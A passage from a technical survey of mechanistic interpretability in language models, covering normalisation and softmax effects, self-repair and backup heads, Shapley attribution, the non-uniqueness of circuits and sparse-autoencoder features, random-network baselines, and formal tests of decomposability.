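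But the new models were overconfident. On the unfiltered collection, the largest one had an average loss of 130, apparently because it was extremely confident and wrong on a few texts. The general overconfidence arises partly because some neurons need normalisation to be useful. These "confidence neurons" have large output weights but change every token's score by about the same amount, so they have little direct effect on the probabilities. Instead, they enlarge the stream, so normalisation shrinks everything else, just as the component that added 4 shrank the other coordinate from 1.41 to 0.85. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating any of the top three raised the loss, but the same ablations had no effect in the version without normalisation. Anyone who studied the original model with a frozen scale would wrongly conclude that these neurons do almost nothing.

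Normalisation also accounts for less of the dependence between components than one might expect:

- Attribution patching is a quick way to estimate what would happen if researchers swapped activations between two prompts. Baroni and colleagues found that it was no more accurate without normalisation, so its errors probably come from other nonlinear steps.
- *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) froze the scale in GPT-2 Small while ablating heads, and the components that compensate for them kept 81% of their extra contribution. Self-repair is therefore mostly not a side effect of rescaling.
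- *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that layers correct each other even in models that apply normalisation in different places, and that normalisation alone does not fully explain it.

Normalisation is fairly easy to correct for because, once training has fixed the multipliers, its effect on each token at each layer depends on a single number, the scale. Researchers who ablate a component can run the network with the scale frozen and with it free, and report the difference. For models that also normalise a layer's output, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) advises including the multipliers in each head's contribution and checking that the contributions add up to between 90% and 110% of the real total. Researchers can also train small models without normalisation. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) did this and found that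 ablations separated the components more cleanly, although the general patterns were the same with normalisation.

### Competition in softmax

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Attention heads use it to set each token's weight. If two tokens have scores of 3 and 4, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. If the second score falls to 0, the first token's weight rises to 0.95, although its own score is still 3.

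Turner and colleagues derived a general rule for this. If a token has weight $A$ and its score falls by $\delta$, every other token's weight is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-A\,(1-e^{-\delta})}$$

In the example, $A$ is 0.73 and $\delta$ is 4, so the factor is about 3.5. If $A$ were 0.01, the factor would be at most about 1.01. Competition therefore matters most when a head gives most of its weight to one or two tokens, as an induction head does when it finds a match.

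When one token's score changes, softmax multiplies the weights of all the other tokens by the same factor, so the ratios between those weights don't change. Researchers can easily correct for this scaling in the model's final softmax, which turns token scores into probabilities, by measuring the difference between two tokens' scores. That difference determines the ratio of their probabilities, whatever the other tokens' scores are.

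Within the network, that doesn't help as much, because a head's output depends on the weights themselves and not only on the ratios between some of them. Attribution graphs avoid the problem by freezing the attention weights, so they don't explain the competition. The rule gives the exact effect of changing one score in one head, but a change in an early layer can alter many scores in many heads. Competition inside the network is therefore harder to correct for than normalisation. Turner and colleagues say it would remain a problem even with a much better set of features.

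### Dictionaries that fit only locally

Researchers usually assume that one dictionary of features works for everything a layer does. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) tests the alternative that a network needs a separate dictionary for each kind of text. Each dictionary could be accurate even if they could not all be combined into one.

Javidnia took about 200,000 activations from the middle of Llama 3.2 3B as it processed prose, web pages and code, and sorted them into 128 clusters. The map for each cluster is the set of 32 directions along which its activations vary most. Javidnia then measured three obstructions to joining the maps:

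- **Jamming** is having more features active in a cluster than there are directions that matter much for predicting the next token. To show that this forces features to interfere, Javidnia squeezed each cluster's features into that smaller number of directions and applied the limit on overlap.
- **Shearing** is a disagreement between two ways of translating from one cluster's map to its neighbour's. One compares the two sets of directions, and the other fits a linear rule to activations near the border. The score is 0 if they agree and 1 if they are exactly opposite.
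- **Holonomy** is what remains when Javidnia combines these disagreements around a closed loop of clusters. Someone who carries an arrow from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round it and back to the pole will find that the arrow has turned by 90 degrees, even if they never twisted it. The score is 0 if nothing has turned and about 1 for random rotations.

The table compares three models, along with a control in which Javidnia replaced Llama's 32 directions in each cluster with random ones.

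| Measurement | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters with guaranteed interference, out of 40 | 35 | 38 | 40 | – |
| Correlation between jamming and measured interference | 0.63 | 0.03 | −0.08 | – |
| Typical shearing (median) | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Average holonomy | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The real maps fit together much better than random ones, but far from perfectly. A holonomy of 0.55 means that, on average, a direction carried round a loop has a cosine similarity of only about 0.7 with its starting direction. Some of this mismatch comes from poorly fitted translations. When Javidnia kept only the better ones, the average holonomy fell to 0.46, but only 17 of the 84 loops remained. The evidence about jamming is weaker, because the jamming score didn't predict interference in Qwen or Gemma.

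A single dictionary is still possible given these results. The clusters all lie in the same 3,072-dimensional space, and the maps disagree because each keeps only 32 dimensions. If the 32 directions for two neighbouring clusters spanned the same space, their translations would agree almost exactly. A network with one large dictionary would also produce shearing if different kinds of text used different entries. So Javidnia has good evidence that no small set of directions works for every context, but researchers train sparse autoencoders to learn thousands or millions of features because they don't expect a small set to work.

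A more direct test would be to train one large sparse autoencoder on all kinds of text and a separate small one on each cluster, keeping the total number of features and the number active per token the same. If the small autoencoders reconstructed the activations much better, or if people needed different descriptions for the same direction in different clusters, the case for an atlas would be much stronger.

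## Whether the effects of parts add up

Contributions add exactly when researchers freeze normalisation and attention. To find out whether effects add in the working network, they have to remove a component and let everything after it respond. Let $Y$ be the score of an answer. Let $z$ be one component's normal output and $m$ the normal outputs of all the others. If a researcher replaces $z$ with $z'$, the others change to $m'$, and the component's two effects are

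$$\text{direct}=Y(z,m)-Y(z',m),\qquad \text{total}=Y(z,m)-Y(z',m')$$

The direct effect minus the total effect is the amount of self-repair. Apart from normalisation, direct effects always add, but total effects need not.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two effects for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model that has the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with the outputs it produced on 15 other prompts, then measured the change in the score of the model's top answer.

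They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information. The total effect was smaller on most prompts and in most layers. The two measures hardly correlated except in the late layers, so ranking layers by one would do little to predict their ranking by the other.

Part of the explanation is that later attention layers compensate. In the main example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

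The other part comes from late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer. When an attention layer stops raising that score, they lower it less. Suppose component $a$ adds 2 to a score and a later component always subtracts half of what $a$ adds, so the score is 1. Without $a$, both contributions vanish and the score is 0. The direct effect of $a$ is 2 and its total effect is 1, even though no other component has started doing what $a$ did.

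These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. They were also quite regular. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the compensation.

The same experiments support the case for separable parts. Ablating an attention layer left the direct effects of other attention layers almost unchanged, except for the layer that compensated. McGrath and colleagues concluded that layers are loosely coupled, which we wouldn't expect of a strongly integrated network. But they tracked only contributions to one answer's score, so they would have missed any changes in a layer that didn't affect that score.

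### Backup heads

A year earlier, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had found a case of compensation in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". Their circuit of 26 heads works in roughly three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
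2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to turn later heads' attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

In the full model, the right name scored 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the heads that carry out the last step, but the margin fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which the researchers called backup name movers, had taken over much of that step.

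They guessed that dropout was responsible. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which would favour networks with spare parts. But McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation outside narrow tasks. They ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied erratically from token to token, from almost none to more than the head's original effect. When it exceeded the original effect, removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

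They found several causes. Changes in normalisation compensated for very roughly 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. A few MLP neurons also counteracted the head, and did so less once it was ablated. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. In a smaller model, they found that the neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

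Rushing and Nanda also suggested a more general reason, the iterative inference hypothesis. If each layer improves on the current prediction, a later head may do whatever still needs doing. Backup heads began to copy names when given the residual stream that name movers normally receive, which supports the hypothesis. But induction heads did not seem to have backups, so it probably covers only some tasks.

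*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name mover grew as GPT-2 received further training on the indirect-object task.

### Repair or a standing counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a network usually does not detect damage and reorganise, although the word "repair" suggests that it does. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

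Instead of deleting that signal, they varied its strength, $\lambda$, from 1 (its normal value) to −1 (its value for the opposite statement). They then measured the contribution $E$ of each later component and fitted a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

A backup that switches on only when the signal disappears would stay level and then jump, whereas a component that always opposes the signal would follow a line with a negative slope $\gamma$, as $b$ does in the example above. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at other strengths fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach fitted the pattern.

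Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may be quite different for other directions. But where the law holds, a researcher can describe a component's response to damage with one number, without a separate account of an emergency mode.

Total effects don't add up even when every response is linear. In the example with $b=-0.5a$, removing $a$ lowers the score by 1, removing $b$ raises it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 1. The separate losses sum to 0, but the joint loss is 1, because the influence of $a$ through $b$ counts in both the total effect of $a$ and the effect of $b$. Non-additive effects therefore don't prove that a network is hard to describe.

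Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the kinds of compensation on the indirect-object task. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and used the identity

$$\text{harm}=\text{direct loss}-\text{release}-\text{backup}-\text{normalisation}$$

Release is the part of the compensation that comes from heads that normally suppress the answer but suppress it less after ablation. Backup is the net change in all other heads and MLPs. When ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, compensation came to 0.97 points of score, including 0.32 from release and 0.51 from backup.

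In a comparison of six Pythia models at a direct loss of 0.5 points, the smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered the whole loss and ended up about 0.05 points ahead. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38 points. One reason is that suppression was worth about 25% of the small model's normal margin, compared with 5% of the large model's, so the small model had more suppression to release. The large model's other attention heads also compensated much less.

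Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in a second family, OPT. So for this task, a head's direct effect seems to predict the damage from removing it better in larger models than in smaller ones, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to divide models into separate parts. This may not hold for other tasks or for models far larger than 12 billion parameters.

### Measuring the interactions

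Compensation is one kind of interaction. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured interactions more generally by changing a head and the rest of the network separately. They paired each of 1,000 indirect-object prompts with one that contained three unrelated names. Let $Y_{11}$ be the result when the head and the rest of the network both have the normal prompt. Replace the first 1 with a 0 if the head's output comes from the unrelated prompt, and the second if everything else does. The interaction is

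$$I=(Y_{11}-Y_{01})-(Y_{10}-Y_{00})$$

The first bracket is the usual ablation result, the loss from replacing the head's output in a normal run. The second is the gain from restoring the head's normal output in an otherwise altered run. The two would be equal if the head's effect didn't depend on the rest of the network. For one name mover, the loss was 0.29 and the gain was 2.58, so the interaction was −2.28. Of the 144 heads, this one ranked twelfth by loss and first by gain.

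Over all the heads, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. But the correlation was 0.996 on a test of subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, where the paired prompts differed by a single word. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that interaction disappears if later layers respond linearly between the two prompts, and that the maximum possible interaction shrinks as the prompts' internal states get closer. Researchers who test only small changes may therefore find that the effects nearly add up and wrongly assume the same is true of larger changes.

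Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact. When the circuit was already ablated, those heads pushed the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them raised the margin by 1.08.

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the same circuit. For each pair, they recorded the strongest synergy (two heads being worth more together than separately) and the strongest redundancy across all combinations of the other eight. The induction head and the S-inhibition heads had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy. The induction head and the duplicate-token head had a redundancy of 0.226 and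 no synergy.

These results fit the three-step description. S-inhibition heads need information from the induction head, while induction and duplicate-token heads both indicate which name has appeared before. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same dependence between the first two steps in all 36 pairs they tested. The name movers fit less well, because they perform the same function but had more synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165). Each score is the maximum over many combinations, so it may exaggerate how much a pair usually interacts.

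Pairwise measurements can also miss interactions entirely. Suppose an output is 1 if an odd number of three inputs are on. The three inputs together determine the output, but knowing only one or two of them doesn't help predict it. Aghilar and colleagues prove that, in this case, standard pairwise scores are either zero or misleadingly spread the three-way effect over the pairs.

Studies of whole language models mostly stop at pairs anyway, because a full decomposition is intractable, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out. The largest is by Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They divided the information that two components carry about a target into four parts:

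$$I(Y;X_1,X_2)=\text{redundant}+\text{unique}_1+\text{unique}_2+\text{synergistic}$$

Redundant information is available from either component alone, and synergistic information only from both together. One study recorded the size of each attention head's output as models wrote 100-token answers, and calculated how the sizes for each pair of heads predicted those at the next token. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. The same pattern appeared among the experts of a DeepSeek model, and it developed during the training of Pythia-1B.

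To test whether synergy matters, researchers ablated the most synergistic attention heads first, which changed the models' behaviour more than ablating heads in random order. They also used reinforcement learning to train only half the heads in a small mathematics model. Training the more synergistic half gave better results than training the more redundant half, by about five standard deviations over five runs each. With ordinary training on worked solutions, it made no difference which half they trained.

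This is some of the broadest evidence for integration in language models, but it is indirect. The size of a head's output captures little of what the output contains, and the study did not cover MLPs in models with ordinary layers. Middle-layer heads may also matter more for reasons unrelated to synergy. Comparing synergistic heads with other heads from the same layers would help settle this.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reports only negative values for three-way interactions between heads in the early layers of three models, which indicates redundancy. This agrees with Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' results for early layers. However, the paper also measures statistical dependence between heads, so it doesn't show how much removing all three heads would reduce performance.

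### Ablating sets

Ablating one component at a time can hide redundancy, but researchers can ablate several together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses this approach to search for backups. It first removes a known group of heads, such as the name movers, and then ablates each remaining head to see which ones now have a larger effect.

In that study, removing the three name movers from GPT-2 Small lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight known backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. When the method ranked all the remaining heads, a known backup came above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. For the best method that measured heads only in the intact network, the figure was 67%. No such method can distinguish a completely dormant backup from a useless head, because the two look the same until something else is removed.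 But on a wider range of tasks, the ranking agreed only weakly with measured repair (an average rank correlation of 0.12).

Some of the eight backups may not be backups in the usual sense. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so these three seem to be additional name movers. Another backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers weren't working, and only this one clearly compensates for their loss.

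The main difficulty is choosing which sets of parts to remove. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the results. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave similar results in both. But when they searched for the sets that made the results differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, so they would have been hard to guess. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, and each additional head doubles the number.

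### Dividing the credit fairly

McGrath and colleagues asked whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that would have compensated. The Shapley value, from game theory, offers a way to divide the credit. It adds components in every possible order, records how much each one raises the output when it arrives, and averages the results. For component $i$ in a set of $N$,

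$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output with only the components in $S$ present.

In the redundant case from the beginning, $\max(a,b)$ with $a=b=3$, whichever component is added first raises the output by 3, and the other adds nothing. Each is added first in half of the orders, so each one's share is 1.5, and the shares sum to the output.

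*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) lists the four conditions that only Shapley values meet. The shares must add up to the whole, interchangeable components must get equal shares, a component that never changes the output must get nothing, and if two outputs are added together, each component's shares must add too. Researchers already use the method inside circuits. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides an attention head's importance among its queries, keys and values, the three vectors the head uses to choose and copy information. That requires testing only eight combinations, but a whole network has far too many to test, so researchers estimate the shares from samples.

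A fair share does not describe a mechanism, as three small networks show:

| Rule and values | Output | Loss without $a$ | Loss without $b$ | Interaction | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$, with $a=b=3$ | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 and 3 |
| $a\times b$, with $a=2$, $b=3$ | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 and 3 |
| $\max(a,b)$, with $a=b=6$ | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 3 and 3 |

The interaction is the output with both components minus the outputs with each alone. The shares are identical because the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the components involved, which follows from a formula in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026). Stopping the behaviour would require removing one component from the second network but both from the third, and the shares do not show this difference.

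The Shapley value also gives components credit for output they would have produced only under other conditions. Suppose the main component outputs 3, and a backup outputs nothing unless the main component is removed, in which case it outputs 3. The two components each get 1.5. That may be reasonable for someone who wants to know what the network could fall back on, but it is misleading as an account of how the network produced this particular answer.

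In a real network, the average can hide a change of sign. By Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures, the 118 heads outside the indirect-object circuit contribute 1.44 with the circuit and −1.08 without it, so their Shapley value as a group is the average, 0.18. That number alone would suggest that they hardly matter. Researchers who want to describe the mechanism should report both contributions and explain what the circuit supplies that makes the other heads helpful instead of harmful.

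## Whether there is one correct division

Ablations and Shapley values measure parts that someone has already chosen. Dividing the same network differently can give different numbers, so it matters whether anything about the network makes one division correct.

### Rotating the hidden units

Take a network with two layers and no nonlinear functions. The first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to give the values of the hidden units, and the second multiplies those by $W_2$ to give the output. Now insert a rotation $R$ and its inverse between the layers:

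$$W_2W_1x=(W_2R^{-1})(RW_1)x$$

The brackets on the right contain the weights of a new network. It gives the same output as the original on every input, but its hidden units have different values.

Suppose the hidden units have values 5 and 10, and the output is the first plus twice the second, or 25. The rotation

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

changes the hidden values to 11 and 2 and the output weights to 2.2 and 0.4. The output is still 24.2 + 0.8 = 25. But the two units contributed 5 and 20 before the rotation, and they contribute 24.2 and 0.8 after it. The effects of ablation add up exactly in both networks, so additive effects don't show that someone has found the right parts.

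Researchers have the weights, so they know which of the two networks they are studying. But they can describe its hidden layer using either set of axes, and nothing in a linear network makes one set better.

A nonlinearity removes most of this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. If the hidden values are 5 and −10, ReLU turns them into 5 and 0. If we first rotate them to −5 and −10, ReLU turns both into 0, and no later matrix can recover the 5. The only linear changes before a ReLU that a later matrix can always undo are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number, neither of which mixes units.

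The network's design determines the axes along which the nonlinearity acts, which is a good mathematical reason to prefer neurons. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone can describe what a neuron does, and it doesn't apply to the residual stream, where no function acts on each coordinate separately. In a model with RMSNorm, one can move the norm's multipliers into the matrices that follow, rotate the entire stream, and adjust every connected matrix to compensate, without changing the output.

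### Trying every explanation of a small network

Even if neurons are the right units, researchers still have to work out which ones matter for a behaviour and what each one computes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's usual tests are strict enough to single out one answer. Statisticians call a question *identifiable* if the evidence can do this.

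They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It was small enough for them to search in two ways:

- **Circuits first.** They tried every possible circuit, deleting the rest of the network each time. They found 85 circuits that still computed the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.
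- **Algorithms first.** They tested two familiar algorithms, "at least one but not both" and "left only or right only", by looking for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied a group's activations from one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

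Even a perfect score on a test that intervenes inside the network may therefore not tell us which of the two algorithms it uses.

The ambiguity grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two. The network also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so researchers have little evidence to choose between interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Language models do far more than four things, so each of their behaviours may be less ambiguous.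 However, the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a simpler example to show how such ambiguity arises. Neurons $A$ and $B$ both copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If ablating a neuron sets it to 0, then $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and the two together each reproduce every output. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves $A$ and $B$ tied, and no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

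A different experiment can distinguish between the explanations. If a researcher sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1. If only $B$ mattered, it would output 0. The corresponding test on $B$ rules out the explanation that only $A$ matters, which leaves the circuit with both neurons. Further experiments can never bring back an explanation that has already failed, but in a large network nobody knows beforehand which experiments will distinguish between the candidates.

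### Different circuits in the same language model

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task in which a model must continue a token sequence that appeared earlier. They used an automated method to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different connections, so someone comparing the diagrams might conclude that the models copy rare tokens in a special way.

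But circuits from one frequency range generally worked on the others. In the four larger models, the connections that most ranges shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated extractions from the same range also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the method picks one of many equivalent circuits each time. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to use two separate mechanisms, and the tests distinguished the mechanisms.

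They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides the problem. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the method had rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite, that alternative circuits were not interchangeable. But it varied seven defensible analysis choices rather than token frequency, so both findings may be right. If they are, a circuit depends more on the researcher's settings than on the examples.

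There is also a theoretical reason to expect several circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that very different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. A large model has so many possible circuits that some with little in common will produce nearly the same final vector. If the model's top answer scores far enough above the alternatives, the small difference between the vectors won't change the prediction.

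*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found fewer alternative circuits when a model was confident, in models from three families, although this argument might lead us to expect more. The paper tested only subsets of the group of neurons that a researcher would have reported, so other circuits could exist elsewhere in the model.

The size of the components matters too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were consistent across inputs, but unrelated tasks largely shared them. Circuits made of neurons differed between tasks but also varied from one input to the next.

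### Dictionaries of different sizes

Sparse autoencoders learn their features from data, but someone still has to choose how many features to allow. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough dictionary would give *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. They mainly compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small.

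First, they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller dictionary had lacked something. In the dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match among the 768 features of the smallest one. One of these was for the phrase "make sure". Most of the other features in the larger dictionary overlapped with features the smaller one already had, so adding them without removing their counterparts usually made the reconstruction worse. Some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features at once, which suggests that larger dictionaries merge features as well as splitting them.

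They then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This second autoencoder divided a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. A language model given descriptions of a feature's pieces picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the original features aren't just sums of these pieces.

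Leask and colleagues have good evidence that dictionary size affects which units researchers find. This is weaker evidence that the network has no preferred units, because the sparsity penalty itself pushes an autoencoder to merge features that often occur together. Leask and colleagues say they don't know whether canonical units exist. The number of subcomponents in parameter decomposition was more stable, but the method could still find different parts each time.

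Groups of features may be more stable than single ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gerasimov and others in which separately trained autoencoders learned different features but the same subspaces. We would expect this if the network determines a subspace but not the axes within it, as in the rotation example.

### Structure in untrained networks

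Features can also come from the text rather than from anything the network has learned. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the number of tests, a standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. A method that finds explanations in a network with random weights has a similar problem, because such a network has learned nothing.

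In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. A language model then described the features, and the researchers tested how well each description identified the tokens on which its feature was active. Randomised models often scored about as well as trained ones, especially among the larger models.

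When they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the scores depend on the network responding consistently to each token. A network with random weights still responds to the word "river" fairly consistently, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. In randomised models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range. A good description of a feature therefore doesn't show that training produced it, but the wider range in later layers of trained models is evidence that training produced some structure.

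*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports similar tests on probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative much more accurately than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers outperformed those on the randomised copies. When the task was to predict the locations of places, probes on the last layers of a small Pythia model clearly outperformed those on its randomised copies, even though the word vectors already carried much of the information.

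Tests that intervene on a network can have the same problem. The same paper cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that methods for matching algorithms to networks can succeed even on random networks. The risk is greatest when researchers allow very complicated maps between activations and the algorithm's steps, because the map itself can then do the computation.

### A formal definition of decomposability

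Some researchers set uniqueness aside and ask whether a network has any acceptable division. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, define this for classifiers. They build one component for each class, and the class whose component gives the highest score becomes the prediction. If $S$ is the set of units in the original network and $S_k$ the set that component $k$ uses, the division has to meet three conditions:

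$$\Pr[\text{disagreement near the boundary}]\le\varepsilon$$

$$\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{|S_i\cup S_j|}\le\gamma\ \text{ for every pair},\qquad \frac{|S_k|}{|S|}\le1-\eta$$

The boundary consists of inputs where a tiny change can alter the predicted class. Even a crude copy will usually agree with the original on inputs far from the boundary, so agreement on those inputs is weak evidence that the copy is accurate. The second condition limits the overlap between components, and the third requires each component to be smaller than the original network. Without these two conditions, someone could copy the entire network for every class and call the copies components.

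In their experiments, Lee and colleagues allowed 10% disagreement, an overlap of 0.5, and components up to 70% of the original size. They approximated the boundary with the 20% of inputs that had the smallest gap between the two highest scores. They kept the trained weights fixed and learned which half of the units to remove for each class.

Their abstract says that language models largely passed and vision models frequently failed, but the detailed results are more mixed. A small BERT model that sorted text into 14 topics passed, with 5.2% disagreement and a largest overlap of 0.36. The same kind of model failed when sorting news into four categories, with 21% disagreement. Both vision models, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed on a standard set of small photographs.

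Lee and colleagues think the language model that passed has fairly separate units for different classes, while vision models use the same features for many classes. In the vision models, components could stay accurate near the boundary only if they shared nearly all their units. This does not explain the failure on news. Each of the four broad news categories may require more of the network than each of the 14 narrow categories in the other collection, but the two collections also differ in other ways.

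The overlap limit is also lenient. Two randomly chosen halves of a network share a quarter of its units and together cover three quarters, so their overlap is about 0.33. The largest overlap in the successful case was only slightly higher. The components therefore differ, but the overlap doesn't show that each topic has its own machinery.

For interpretability, the main lesson is narrower than the word "decompositionality" suggests, because the test concerns division by class, and failing it is little evidence about division into features. A vision model can fail and still have features that are easy to describe. Curve detectors, for example, are useful for recognising many kinds of object, so we should expect the components for those classes to share them. Passing the test doesn't make a model easy to understand either, since a component that recognises one topic can still be a network that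 nobody understands.

### Natural parts or a traceable model

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) set a different standard. They want explanations of a model's parts to combine, following the way the parts connect, into an explanation of the whole that agrees with what the model does. Among explanations that are accurate enough, they prefer the shortest.

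They describe a trade-off in which more freedom to rewrite a model may let researchers find more natural parts but makes those parts harder to trace back to the original. The table adapts their comparison of methods.

| What researchers study | What has to match the original model | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Everything, since these are its own parts | Functions that span several heads or occupy part of one |
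| Transcoders | Each replaced layer separately | Patterns that span several layers |
| Attribution graphs | The behaviour of the whole model | A definite link from each feature to an original component |
| New models trained with mostly zero weights | Nothing | An explanation of the original |

This explains why one method can seem better by one standard and worse by another, as the cross-layer transcoder did with the Copenhagen features.

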